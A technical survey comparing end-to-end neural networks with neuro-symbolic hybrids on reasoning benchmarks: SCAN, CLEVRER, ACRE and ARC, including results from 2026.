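Researchers have studied the parser's problem without images. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands paired with the actions that carry them out. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" means repeating a right turn and a jump four times.

When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best standard recurrent network got 99.8% of the test commands right. They then held back every command that combined "jump" with other words. The networks trained on "jump" by itself and on commands such as "walk twice" and "run around left". On the held-back commands, such as "jump twice", the best network scored 1.2%. In another test, the networks had to produce longer sequences of actions than any in training, and the best scored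 20.8%.

The result was very different when the same experiment used "turn left" instead of "jump": the networks carried out about 90% of the commands correctly. Turning left is also part of commands such as "walk left", so the networks had plenty of practice with it. The remaining errors were still strange. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", so it had evidently not learned a general rule for "and".

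Accuracy improved slowly with more examples. After training on 8 different commands that combined "jump" with other words, a network got 38.3% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that had the rule for "twice" would need none of these examples. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) responded to these experiments by cautioning that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, so a high score on it is not conclusive either.

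### A symbolic machine for SCAN

*Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020) presents NeSS, a hybrid that solved SCAN. Its symbolic part is a machine with a stack, which can hold one piece of a command while the machine works on another. The machine has seven operations, such as reading the next word, translating a word into actions, and joining or repeating sequences of actions. A neural network chooses each operation.

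The network in NeSS bases each choice on the next word, the top two levels of the stack and a small memory, not on the whole command. The rule for "twice" can therefore work on whatever sequence is on the stack, whether it came from "walk" or "jump". NeSS learned from commands and actions alone, starting with the shortest commands and searching for a series of operations that gave the right result.

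NeSS scored 100% on the "jump" test, the longer sequences and two other versions of SCAN in all five training runs. A neural network with a soft, learned version of a stack scored 17% on the longer sequences. NeSS also learned a miniature language from 14 examples and then made no errors, while people averaged 84.3% on the same task.

Besides the stack machine, NeSS relies on sorting words into categories by the operations they trigger, which puts "twice" and "thrice" in the same category. Without these categories, it scored 100% in only two of five runs and about 20% in the other three. In those three runs, it could read "jump around right thrice" as "jump around" combined with "right thrice", because no training example showed that "thrice" is applied after "around", as "twice" is.

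Success on SCAN did not always carry over to other language tasks. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (2022) reports that NeSS scored about 0% on PCFG, another artificial-language test, while a different hybrid scored 100% on both. A symbolic part can make generalisation exact, but only if its operations suit the task.

### Training a network to combine words

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) solved the "jump" test with training alone. Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In every task, the network received a few made-up instructions with their correct outputs, and then had to carry out a new instruction. Because the words changed meaning from task to task, the network had to infer their meanings from the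 examples and combine them, rather than rely on memorised meanings.

On SCAN's "jump" test, the network's error rate was below 1%. Lake and Baroni also compared it with 25 people on a task with invented words. People's answers followed the rules in 80.7% of cases, and the network's did in 82.4%. The rates are close partly because Lake and Baroni included human-like mistakes in the training data, at roughly the rate people make them. The best of their ten networks made no errors when it gave its most probable answer each time.

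This result weakens the claim that a system needs a symbolic component to combine words systematically, but it doesn't remove the need for prior knowledge. The researchers built knowledge of grammar into the training tasks, just as the shuffled boards gave knowledge of Sudoku to networks that had no solver. For SCAN, they repeatedly exchanged the meanings of words, which requires knowing which words are interchangeable. The benchmark tests covered new words and word combinations, but not new sentence structures.

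Critics have focused on that last restriction. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) points out that the evidence for the method comes from test tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. When the structure of the tasks changed in controlled ways, the networks stopped applying the grammar. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that the method is closer to ordinary pretraining on one very large task than to learning how to learn. However, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* offers some independent support for the method, describing networks that, after similar training, handled pairings of colours and animals missing from their examples.

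### Symbol-like structure in ordinary networks

If ordinary networks can learn to combine words, they may represent something like symbols internally. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found evidence of this in August 2026. They started from the problem of word order. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. A solution from cognitive science is to combine each word with its position before adding:

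$$v = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The vector $f_i$ stands for a word, such as "cats", and $r_i$ for its role, such as subject. $\otimes$ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, so "cats as subject" and "cats as object" get different results. $W$ and $b$ rescale and shift the total to fit the network being studied.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal vectors of seven language models. In one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, they then replaced the model's representations of the input with the formula's output while it worked on six tasks covering arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. Its accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

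McCoy and colleagues could also edit the representations. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 types of edit, the model changed its answer as predicted about 90% of the time. For nearly all the tasks, the formula also worked for pairings of words and roles that they had left out when fitting it. The model must therefore combine words and roles in a regular way, because the formula could not have predicted pairs that were stored separately.

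These findings suggest that a network can have symbols that nobody built into it. Editing the symbol-like parts changes what the model does, so the symbols seem to be more than a convenience for human observers. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbolic systems without implementing them exactly. However, the researchers had to guess the relevant roles in advance, and they studied simple, regular tasks.

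Despite these findings, there is still a case for built-in structure. Symbol-like structure that emerges from training on far more text than a child hears is not evidence of data efficiency, and a network with orderly representations may still fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop the structure only for combinations it has seen in training. They cite a 2020 experiment in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object.

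## Videos of colliding objects

Videos can test abstraction harder than new combinations of words can, because questions can be about events that never took place. *CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019), by nearly the same team as NS-VQA, contains 20,000 five-second videos in which CLEVR's cubes, spheres and cylinders slide across a table and collide. Hybrids at first scored much higher than end-to-end networks on the hardest questions about these videos. An end-to-end network then outscored them, and later a hybrid with a built-in physics simulator took the top score by a smaller margin.

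### What happened, why, what next and what if

CLEVRER has more than 300,000 questions of four kinds. Descriptive questions ask what happened, such as "What shape is the second object to collide with the green object?", and have one-word answers. Explanatory questions ask which objects or earlier events were responsible for a collision. Predictive questions ask what will happen next. The designers know the answers because they simulated seven seconds of motion and showed only the first five. Counterfactual questions ask what would happen without one of the objects.

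All but the descriptive questions offer up to four options, any number of which can be correct. A system gets credit for a question only if it judges every option correctly. Random guessing gets half of the individual options right, but only 10.3% of counterfactual questions.

Each question comes with a program, as in CLEVR. For "Which event will happen if the rubber sphere is removed?", the program finds the rubber sphere, lists the events that would happen without it, and checks whether the event in the answer option is on the list. The middle step is a single operation, `Get_counterfact`, but it accounts for most of the difficulty because the system has to work out how all the other objects would have moved.

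### A symbolic program with learned physics

Yi and colleagues built a hybrid called NS-DR (Neuro-Symbolic Dynamic Reasoning), which combines NS-VQA's learned perception, parser and hand-written executor with a network that predicts motion. In the motion network, objects exchange messages, much like the cells of the relational network for Sudoku:

$$e_{ij} = f_R(c_{ij}, h_i, h_j), \qquad h_i \leftarrow f_O\Big(c_i, \sum_j e_{ij}, h_i\Big)$$

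Here $c_i$ encodes the recent position and appearance of object $i$, $c_{ij}$ encodes the pair of objects $i$ and $j$, and $h_i$ holds the effects that have reached object $i$ so far. The learned function $f_R$ computes the effect of one object on another, and the learned function $f_O$ combines these effects. After two rounds of these updates, the network predicts where each object will be next and which objects will collide, and uses these predictions as input for the next step. To answer a counterfactual question, NS-DR deletes the object and uses the network to predict how the others would move.

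This system needed a lot of supervision. Its designers supplied 4,000 frames annotated with the outline, colour, shape and material of every object, as well as collision labels and 1,000 questions with their programs.

NS-DR answered 42.2% of counterfactual questions correctly, compared with 13.7% for a video version of MAC. Giving MAC the objects' outlines and attributes as well raised its score to 25.1%, although object features had hurt it on CLEVR. TbD, which also trained on 1,000 programs but has no part that predicts motion, scored 4.4%, so a program alone was evidently not enough to answer these questions well.

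NS-DR's lead was largest on explanatory questions, where it scored 79.6% and the better version of MAC scored 22.3%. These questions are only about events in the video, and the DSL has an operation that returns every cause of a given event. The designers therefore supplied NS-DR with the definition of a cause, while MAC had to infer it from the answers.

### Fewer labels, the same weakness

The Dynamic Concept Learner (DCL) applies the Concept Learner's training method to video. *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) removed the labels for attributes and collisions but kept a pretrained object detector and the 1,000 programs. DCL learns concepts for colours, shapes and materials, and for events such as "collision". It links the detected boxes into a track for each object, then uses the learned colours, shapes and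 materials to correct tracks that jump from one object to another.

DCL also avoids collision labels when it predicts motion. Its motion network predicts each object's position and a small image of its appearance, and DCL pastes these images into an artificial scene. DCL can then recognise collisions in that scene using the collision concept it learned from real scenes.

DCL classified colour, shape and material correctly over 99% of the time and collisions 96.9% of the time. The learned concepts also transferred to a new task, finding videos that match a description. Chen and colleagues had to train a new parser for this task but did not train the perception network further. For descriptions of objects, DCL achieved an average precision of 73.1%, against 16.9% for the better of two standard video-search networks.

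DCL also worked on a small set of real videos of block towers, some of which fell over. After training on 393 videos, it correctly answered 92.6% of questions about 100 others, compared with 87.7% for MAC. Most of the difference came from counting questions such as "How many objects are falling?"

But on CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, DCL scored 46.5%, only 4.3 points above NS-DR. Restoring the attribute and collision labels raised this to 46.9%, so poor recognition was not the main problem. Both teams point to the motion network, whose predictions become less accurate over longer periods.

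### A transformer that overtook the hybrids

*Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) introduced Aloe, a transformer without a parser, a DSL or a separate motion network. A network called MONet divides each frame into up to eight objects and turns each one into a vector. MONet learned to do this by reconstructing images, so it needed no labels. With 25 frames per video, the transformer receives 200 object vectors, along with the words of the question.

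The transformer's main operation is self-attention, in which every vector takes in information from all the others, weighted by learned measures of relevance. The vector for a cube in one frame can therefore take in information from the vector for a sphere in another frame or for the word "sphere" in the question. Finally, an ordinary classifier chooses the answer.

Aloe also learns by predicting hidden objects. During training, Ding and colleagues blanked out some of the object vectors and added a penalty for wrong reconstructions:

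$$\lambda \sum_{t,i} \tau_{ti}\, \lVert f(\mu'_{ti}) - \mu_{ti} \rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_{ti}$ is the original vector of object $i$ in frame $t$, and $\mu'_{ti}$ is the transformer's output in its place. The learned function $f$ converts this output into a prediction, $\tau_{ti}$ is 1 for the vectors to predict and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Hiding one object per frame worked best. To predict the hidden vectors, the transformer has to learn something about how objects move, and it can learn this from videos that have no accompanying questions.

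The table shows the share of whole questions that each system answered correctly.

| System | Supervision | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 29.2% | 8.1% | 25.5% | 10.3% |
| MAC with object information | Answers, object outlines and attributes | 86.4% | 22.3% | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| NS-DR | 1,000 programs, object outlines, attributes, collisions | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
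| DCL | Answers, 1,000 programs, pretrained object detector | 90.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 46.5% |
| Aloe | Answers | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |

Aloe had the least supervision and scored best on every kind of question. The hybrids had the designers' definition of a cause built in, but Aloe learned it from data and applied it more accurately, presumably because errors in the hybrids' perception and parsing carried over into their answers.

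Aloe also roughly matched the earlier best results with 40% less labelled data, meaning videos with questions and answers. The penalty for wrong reconstructions still used all the videos. With half of the labelled data, Aloe scored 37% on counterfactual questions, which was still behind NS-DR and DCL, and only 13% without the penalty. Much of its data efficiency therefore came from learning from unlabelled videos.

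### Counterfactual questions without counterfactual reasoning

The counterfactual scores are less impressive than they look. Ding and colleagues found that about 47% of these questions remove an object that never hit anything, so its absence changes nothing. Of the rest, about 45% have the same correct answer with or without the object. A system that described the video perfectly but ignored the removal would therefore answer about 71% of the counterfactual questions correctly, far more than NS-DR or DCL.

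This suggests that the hybrids scored low partly because their programs predict the motion again from the start for every counterfactual question, even when the removed object made no difference. Errors in the predicted motion can then produce a wrong answer although the video showed the right one. An end-to-end network does not have to repeat the prediction and can use the motion in the video.

This shortcut may explain part of Aloe's lead, but not all of it. On the remaining 29% of questions, where the removal does change the answer, Aloe scored 59.8%, well above chance.

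### Which parts of Aloe mattered

Ding and colleagues removed or replaced one part of Aloe at a time:

| Version | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |
| No prediction of hidden objects | 91.0% | 92.8% | 82.8% | 68.7% |
| Attention within frames, then between whole frames | 80.6% | 87.4% | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Grid of image features instead of objects | 74.9% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 32.4% |
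| Ordinary layers instead of self-attention | 45.4% | 16.0% | 27.7% | 9.9% |

Without self-attention, Aloe did no better than guessing on counterfactual questions, even though the replacement layers had more weights. It lost 43 points when its input was a grid instead of objects. The network that produced the grid had already been trained on CLEVR, so a lack of pretraining does not explain that loss.

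Even with objects and self-attention, the score fell by 20 points when objects in different frames could not attend to each other directly. In that version, the model could relate a cube only to another frame as a whole, which mixed up the cube's earlier positions with those of everything else.

These results help to explain the Concept Learner's lead on CLEVR. The attempt to give its rivals a list of objects failed because their architectures could not use one. Aloe's architecture can, and when Ding and colleagues gave a version of Aloe the true outlines of the objects in CLEVR's images, it scored 99.5%, about the same as the best hybrids. An end-to-end network can therefore reason very well about a list of objects. Ding and colleagues did not repeat the test with a tenth of the images, so it is still unclear how much of the Concept Learner's data efficiency came from its list.

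### Learning what a Blicket is

*ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tests a different kind of causal reasoning, with a task based on an experiment with young children. A machine lights up when a "Blicket" is placed on it, and which objects are Blickets changes from problem to problem. Each problem has six pictures of objects on the machine, followed by four questions about whether other sets of objects would light it up. The possible answers are yes, no and undetermined.

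Counting how often an object appears with a lit machine is not enough to identify Blickets. Suppose the machine lights up for objects A and B together, and also for A alone. B has only appeared on a lit machine, but A explains both results, so they don't show whether B is a Blicket. Psychologists call this backward blocking.

The best hybrid in Zhang and colleagues' tests, NS-Opt, uses an object detector trained on labelled objects and then fits a causal graph to the six pictures. NS-Opt scored 67% and Aloe 94% on a test in which the machine lit up more often than in training. On a test with unfamiliar combinations of shape, material and colour, NS-Opt scored 69% and Aloe 92%. Aloe used settings from an object-tracking task, with no adjustment for ACRE.

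The biggest difference was in backward blocking, where Aloe scored 94% and NS-Opt 16% on the first test. NS-Opt did better on questions that require combining evidence from several pictures, scoring 88% to Aloe's 71%.

This result counts against one hybrid, not against symbolic reasoning in general. NS-Opt's causal graph consists of small neural networks, which it fits from scratch to just six pictures, while Aloe learned from the answers to thousands of problems. A problem has at most eight different objects, so there are at most 256 ways to decide which are Blickets. A simple program given the machine's rule could check them all and answer "undetermined" whenever those that fit the pictures gave different answers. As in Sudoku, success depends on whether the designers supply the right rule.

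### Is a list of objects a symbolic component?

Aloe is a clear success for end-to-end networks only if its list of objects does not count as symbolic. It arguably does. NS-DR and DCL also start by dividing a scene into separate objects, each with its own description, which lets their programs filter and count them. Aloe's designers built in the assumption that scenes consist of objects, and Sutton names objects among the ideas that researchers should stop building in. If objects are symbolic, the drop from 75.6% to 32.4% without them shows how valuable a symbolic component can be.

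One argument against this is that Aloe's object vectors lack the fixed meaning that lets a program rely on a symbol such as RED. The vectors have no names, and no hand-written operation uses them. MONet learned to produce them from unlabelled images, and it often changes an object's position in the list from one frame to the next, so the transformer has to match objects across frames.

The second reading fits better with the usual definition of a hybrid, because Aloe has no explicit program, logic or solver. The ablations matter more than the label, because they separate the effect of object structure from that of a symbolic program, which earlier comparisons had combined. On CLEVRER, an end-to-end network needed object structure but not a symbolic program to beat the hybrids of its time.

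Aloe is harder to interpret than a hybrid with explicit symbolic steps, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Its attention weights offer hints, such as a focus on a cylinder just as it seems about to hit a cube, but they don't show how the network reached its answer. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that a hybrid's separate parts are easier to reuse for a related task.

### A physics simulator for each video

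The hybrids' reply was to replace the learned motion network with the laws of physics. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language*, built VRDP, which keeps DCL's parser, concepts and executor but adds a hand-written simulator of friction, rotation and collisions. For two colliding objects, for example, the simulator changes the velocity of the first by

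$$\Delta \vec{v}_1 = -(1 + r_1 r_2)\,\frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,\big(\vec{d} \cdot (\vec{v}_1 - \vec{v}_2)\big)\,\vec{d}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r_1$ and $r_2$ measure how bouncy the objects are, and $\vec{d}$ is the direction of the impact. If a perfectly bouncy object hits a stationary one of the same mass head-on, the formula makes it stop dead. If the stationary object is five times as heavy, the first one bounces back at two thirds of its speed.

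VRDP only has to learn the numbers that go into this formula, not the formula itself. It adjusts the masses, bounciness and starting velocities until the simulated tracks best match those in the video. A single video can be enough for this, but not always. If an object never collides, VRDP can't infer its mass and has to use a default value. To answer a counterfactual question about what would happen without an object, VRDP removes it and runs the simulation again.

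All three versions of VRDP trained on answers and 1,000 programs, but they differed in how much they were told about objects:

| System | Additional supervision | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloe | None | 87.5% | 75.6% |
| VRDP | Programs | 83.8% | 75.7% |
| VRDP | Programs, object detector | 89.2% | 80.7% |
| VRDP | Programs, object detector, attribute labels | 91.4% | 84.3% |

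The paper reports that VRDP improved on Aloe by 4.5% on predictive questions and 11.5% on counterfactual ones. These are relative improvements for the version with the most supervision, equal to 3.9 and 8.7 percentage points. Without a supervised object detector, VRDP only matched Aloe on counterfactual questions and did worse on predictive ones. Aloe outperformed every version of VRDP on descriptive and explanatory questions.

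VRDP's advantage in data efficiency is more convincing. When trained on 20% of the data, it did about as well as other systems trained on 80%, and its counterfactual accuracy was more than five times Aloe's. A smaller training set hardly affects the simulator, because its laws are already correct and it fits the remaining numbers to each video separately.

The simulator also made new concepts easier to learn. Ding, Chen and colleagues wrote questions about what would happen if an object were heavier or lighter, and gave each system 25 videos to learn from. VRDP answered 75.6% of the new questions correctly, compared with 26.7% for Aloe and 22.0% for MAC. VRDP had an advantage because its simulator already contained a number for each object's mass, whereas nothing in the other systems' earlier training had required one.

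As with the Concept Learner's DSL, VRDP's built-in knowledge closely matches the way the dataset was made. CLEVRER's videos come from a physics engine that simulates rigid objects, and VRDP uses the same kind of engine to model motion. A test on real billiards videos is therefore useful. VRDP answered 80.6% of questions correctly, compared with 72.2% for the best learned motion network, but with only five test videos and six questions per video, the difference is two or three answers. VRDP's predictions of the balls' positions are stronger evidence, with a 62% smaller error over the longer of two periods.

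### The program or the physics?

VRDP's ablations suggest that most of its gain on counterfactual questions came from accurate estimates of physical quantities rather than from the symbolic program. When VRDP estimated all the quantities at once, it scored 49.6%, little better than DCL. Its score rose to 74.1% when it first estimated starting positions and velocities from the frames before any collision, and to 84.3% when it also estimated mass and bounciness from gradually longer stretches of video. All three versions used the same program and laws of physics and differed only in how accurately they estimated the quantities.

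Results from the other systems support the same conclusion. NS-DR and DCL had similar programs but less accurate physics, and scored under 50%. Aloe had no program and scored 75.6%.

The program was still useful because it let the designers swap in a better simulator. VRDP could reuse DCL's question-answering machinery almost unchanged, while Aloe has no separate motion component to replace. None of these experiments gave an end-to-end network the simulator's output, so they don't show whether the program helped in any other way.

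VRDP's hand-written simulator is explicit knowledge, so VRDP supports the claim that built-in knowledge reduces the data a model needs. But the knowledge that mattered was about how objects move, not how to break a question into steps.

### General models on the same videos

General vision-language models, which train on large collections of images and text before they learn a particular task, have since become another end-to-end alternative. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion weights that is small by current standards, on 4,400 examples from CLEVRER and 8,000 from NExT-QA, a set of real videos. It got 90.6% of CLEVRER test items right, though most of the items were single answer options.

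This is a more lenient measure than accuracy on whole questions. On counterfactual questions, for instance, DCL gets 46.5% of whole questions right but 80.4% of individual options, and Aloe gets 75.6% and 91.4%. The general model therefore didn't clearly beat Aloe, but it scored similarly using only a small part of CLEVRER's training set. Its prior knowledge came from pretraining instead of a DSL.

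Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy also trained a version to write out its reasoning before answering. They ran CLEVRER's own programs on the true scenes and turned each step into a short question, an answer, and a box marking the relevant object in the video. With these chains of steps, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 73.9%. A model trained only on CLEVRER chains reached 85.1%, or 87.0% after reinforcement learning. It was better at descriptive questions than a model trained by reinforcement learning on answers alone, but worse at predictive and counterfactual ones. The chains could include only what was visible in the video, so they had no steps for working out unseen motion.

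A written chain is also a weaker explanation than an execution trace. An executor computes its answer from the steps in the trace, but a language model can write a step that has no effect on its answer. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy tested for this by blacking out the boxes that a model had cited and asking the question again. Across five models, 9.7% of correct answers on CLEVRER became wrong, compared with 4.5% when they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere. On the real videos, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%, so the answers hardly depended on the cited boxes, even though most of these boxes were in roughly the right place. This is possibly because the objects stayed in view for most of each video, so the model could find them in other frames.

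## ARC puzzles

Designers of hybrid systems for Sudoku and CLEVRER could supply correct rules in advance because the rules within each task were the same for every problem. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to infer from a few examples. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced ARC in 2019. For several years, programs that searched for the rule did much better than neural networks. By late 2026, general-purpose language models were solving nearly all the puzzles in ARC's first two versions. This is a success for neuro-symbolic systems only if a language model that writes code is considered neuro-symbolic.

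### A new rule in every puzzle

An ARC puzzle typically has two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver receives a new first grid and has to produce the matching second grid with every cell correct, usually within two attempts. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells, each in one of ten colours.

Chollet wanted to test how efficiently a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. Case and Danger's 2026 paper about an ARC solver, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, explains why this is hard for both symbolic and neural AI. Nobody can write the rules in advance because they differ in every puzzle, and two to six examples are far too few to train a neural network in the usual way. To keep the puzzles fair, Chollet based the rules only on concepts that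 nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting, and same or different.

Program search seemed well suited to ARC because most of its rules are short and exact. A computer can check a candidate program by running it on the examples, and a correct program works on a grid of any size. According to *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the early successful systems all searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. The competition report *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) says that networks that predicted the output grid directly first scored above zero in late 2023.

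### One puzzle, two methods

In this invented puzzle, the numbers stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
1 0 0     0 0 1      3 3 0     0 3 3      0 0 0     ? ? ?
0 2 0  →  0 2 0      0 0 0  →  0 0 0      4 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     0 0 0      5 5 0     ? ? ?
```

Suppose a search program has four operations: rotate the grid clockwise, mirror it left to right, mirror it top to bottom, or push the coloured cells in each row to the right. Mirroring top to bottom fails on example 1 because it would move the 1 to the bottom row. Pushing to the right fails because it would move the 2. Rotation fits example 1, since it moves the top left cell to the top right and keeps the centre cell in place, but in example 2 it would put the 3s in a column. Only mirroring left to right fits both examples. On the test grid, it gives an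 empty top row, then `0 0 4` and `0 5 5`.

A network that predicts the output directly reads all the grids as a string of digits and writes the answer one cell at a time. Its probability of getting the whole grid right is the product of its probabilities for the correct colour in each cell:

$$\Pr[y] = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr[y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}, \text{puzzle}]$$

Here $y$ is the correct grid, $y_i$ is its $i$-th cell, and $n$ is the number of cells. If the network has a 0.95 probability of getting each cell right, it completes all nine cells of this puzzle correctly 63% of the time. For a grid with 900 cells, even a probability of 0.999 per cell gives a fully correct grid only 41% of the time.

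The network also does not output an explicit rule that could be checked against the examples. However, it always produces an answer, whereas a search fails if no combination of its operations fits the examples.

A program that fits the examples can still be wrong. "Reverse the top row and leave the rest alone" fits both examples here, but it would leave the test grid unchanged.

### Searching with a neural guide

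The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 50 operations, there are 50⁶, or about 16 billion, six-step programs. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, became the template for making such searches manageable. It builds a library of reusable routines and trains a neural network to predict which ones a task needs.

DreamCoder repeats three phases. It first searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks, starting with those the network considers most likely. It then looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions and adds them to the library if this makes everything shorter overall. In simplified form, it chooses the library $L$ that minimises

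$$\text{size}(L) + \sum_{t} \text{size}(p_t \text{ written with } L),$$

where $p_t$ is the program that solves task $t$. Finally, it generates random programs from the library, runs them to create practice tasks, and trains the network to recover each program from its inputs and outputs. New routines can build on earlier ones. Working with lists of numbers, DreamCoder created a routine for finding the largest number, used it in another for finding the *n*th largest, and used that one to sort a list.

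A hypothetical example shows how much the library and the network can each help. Suppose a program needs six steps and the library already contains three of them as a single routine. The program then needs only four choices from 51 operations, which leaves 6.8 million possible programs. If the network gives the right operation a probability of 0.2 at each step, about one in 625 sampled programs will be correct.

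Large language models later took over the network's role. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes Jeremy Berman's method, in which a language model wrote several Python functions for each puzzle. The method scored every function on the examples and had the model revise the functions. In December 2024, the method solved 53.6% of the puzzles in a public competition. Python has no special operations for grids, so the language model's training had to supply the knowledge that a hand-written DSL used to provide.

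### Programs and predictions solve different puzzles

Li and colleagues compared the two methods under unusually equal conditions. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-weight language model to write Python programs and another to predict output grids, using the same puzzles for both.

To create these puzzles, the researchers wrote programs by hand for 100 ARC training tasks, each with a description of the rule and a function for generating new input grids. Larger language models then recombined these programs into 100,000 new puzzles. At test time, the program writer produced 2,048 programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced every example.

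On ARC's 400 public evaluation puzzles, the model that writes programs scored 18.8% and the model that predicts answers directly scored 15.3%. A combined system, which used a program if one fitted and direct prediction otherwise, scored 26.5%. Most puzzles that one model solved were not solved by the other. Li and colleagues retrained the models from different random starting points and found that models of the same kind solved similar puzzles, so the difference was not due to chance. Programs worked better for counting and for combining several concepts, while direct prediction worked better for perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical.

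The two systems had nearly equal prior knowledge, but the program-writing system had the advantages of training on the correct programs as well as the grids and of being able to make thousands of attempts and check them.

Scaling up raised all the scores. With 160 seeds, up to 400,000 training puzzles and 20,000 programs per test puzzle, the program writer reached 38%. The predictor reached 43%, helped by some further training on each test puzzle's own examples. Together they scored 56.75%, close to the average person's 60.2% but far below the best people's 97.8%. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that, across teams, the best single system of each kind scored around 40% and all the top scores came from combining the two kinds.

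The program writer needed a lot of computation. When Li and colleagues limited it to a few hundred programs per puzzle to meet the competition's limits, it solved 4% of the private test puzzles, compared with 18% for a reduced predictor. The combined system scored 19% on the private puzzles and 36.5% on the public ones, so scores from the two sets are not directly comparable.

Li and colleagues argue that their system is data-efficient because its real training data is the 160 seeds, not the 400,000 puzzles. Generating more puzzles from the seeds kept helping after adding more seeds had stopped doing so. But the seeds are worked solutions to ARC tasks, and they come with a hand-written library for jobs such as detecting symmetry and extracting objects. The language models that recombined them had also learned from large amounts of text and code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the system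 starts from manually encoded knowledge, and suggest letting it expand its own library, as DreamCoder did.

### Scores in late 2026

In 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. The new version excludes the kinds of puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of its new puzzles combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human baseline.

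These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* from October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the test setup. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the "provider adapter" setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and software condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger version of GPT-6.2, scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% without it.

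ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives costs for the previous version. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter for about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

Cheaper systems have improved too. ARC Prize's competition requires entries to run offline on limited hardware. The 2025 winner scored 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026 and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

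### Does a language model that writes code count as a hybrid?

A language model that solves puzzles by writing and running Python fits the usual definition of a hybrid, because the Python interpreter is an explicit symbolic component that runs every program exactly as written. Frieder (2026) describes such a system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. Several copies of a language model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. Frieder credits many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component.

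Frieder's agents write their own programs in a general programming language, whereas the Concept Learner uses 13 operations that its designers wrote to match the questions. ARC offers some of the best evidence for hybrids if systems like Frieder's count. But if a hybrid must have symbolic operations that its designers wrote for the task, ARC is now evidence against hybrids, because the highest-scoring models have no such operations.

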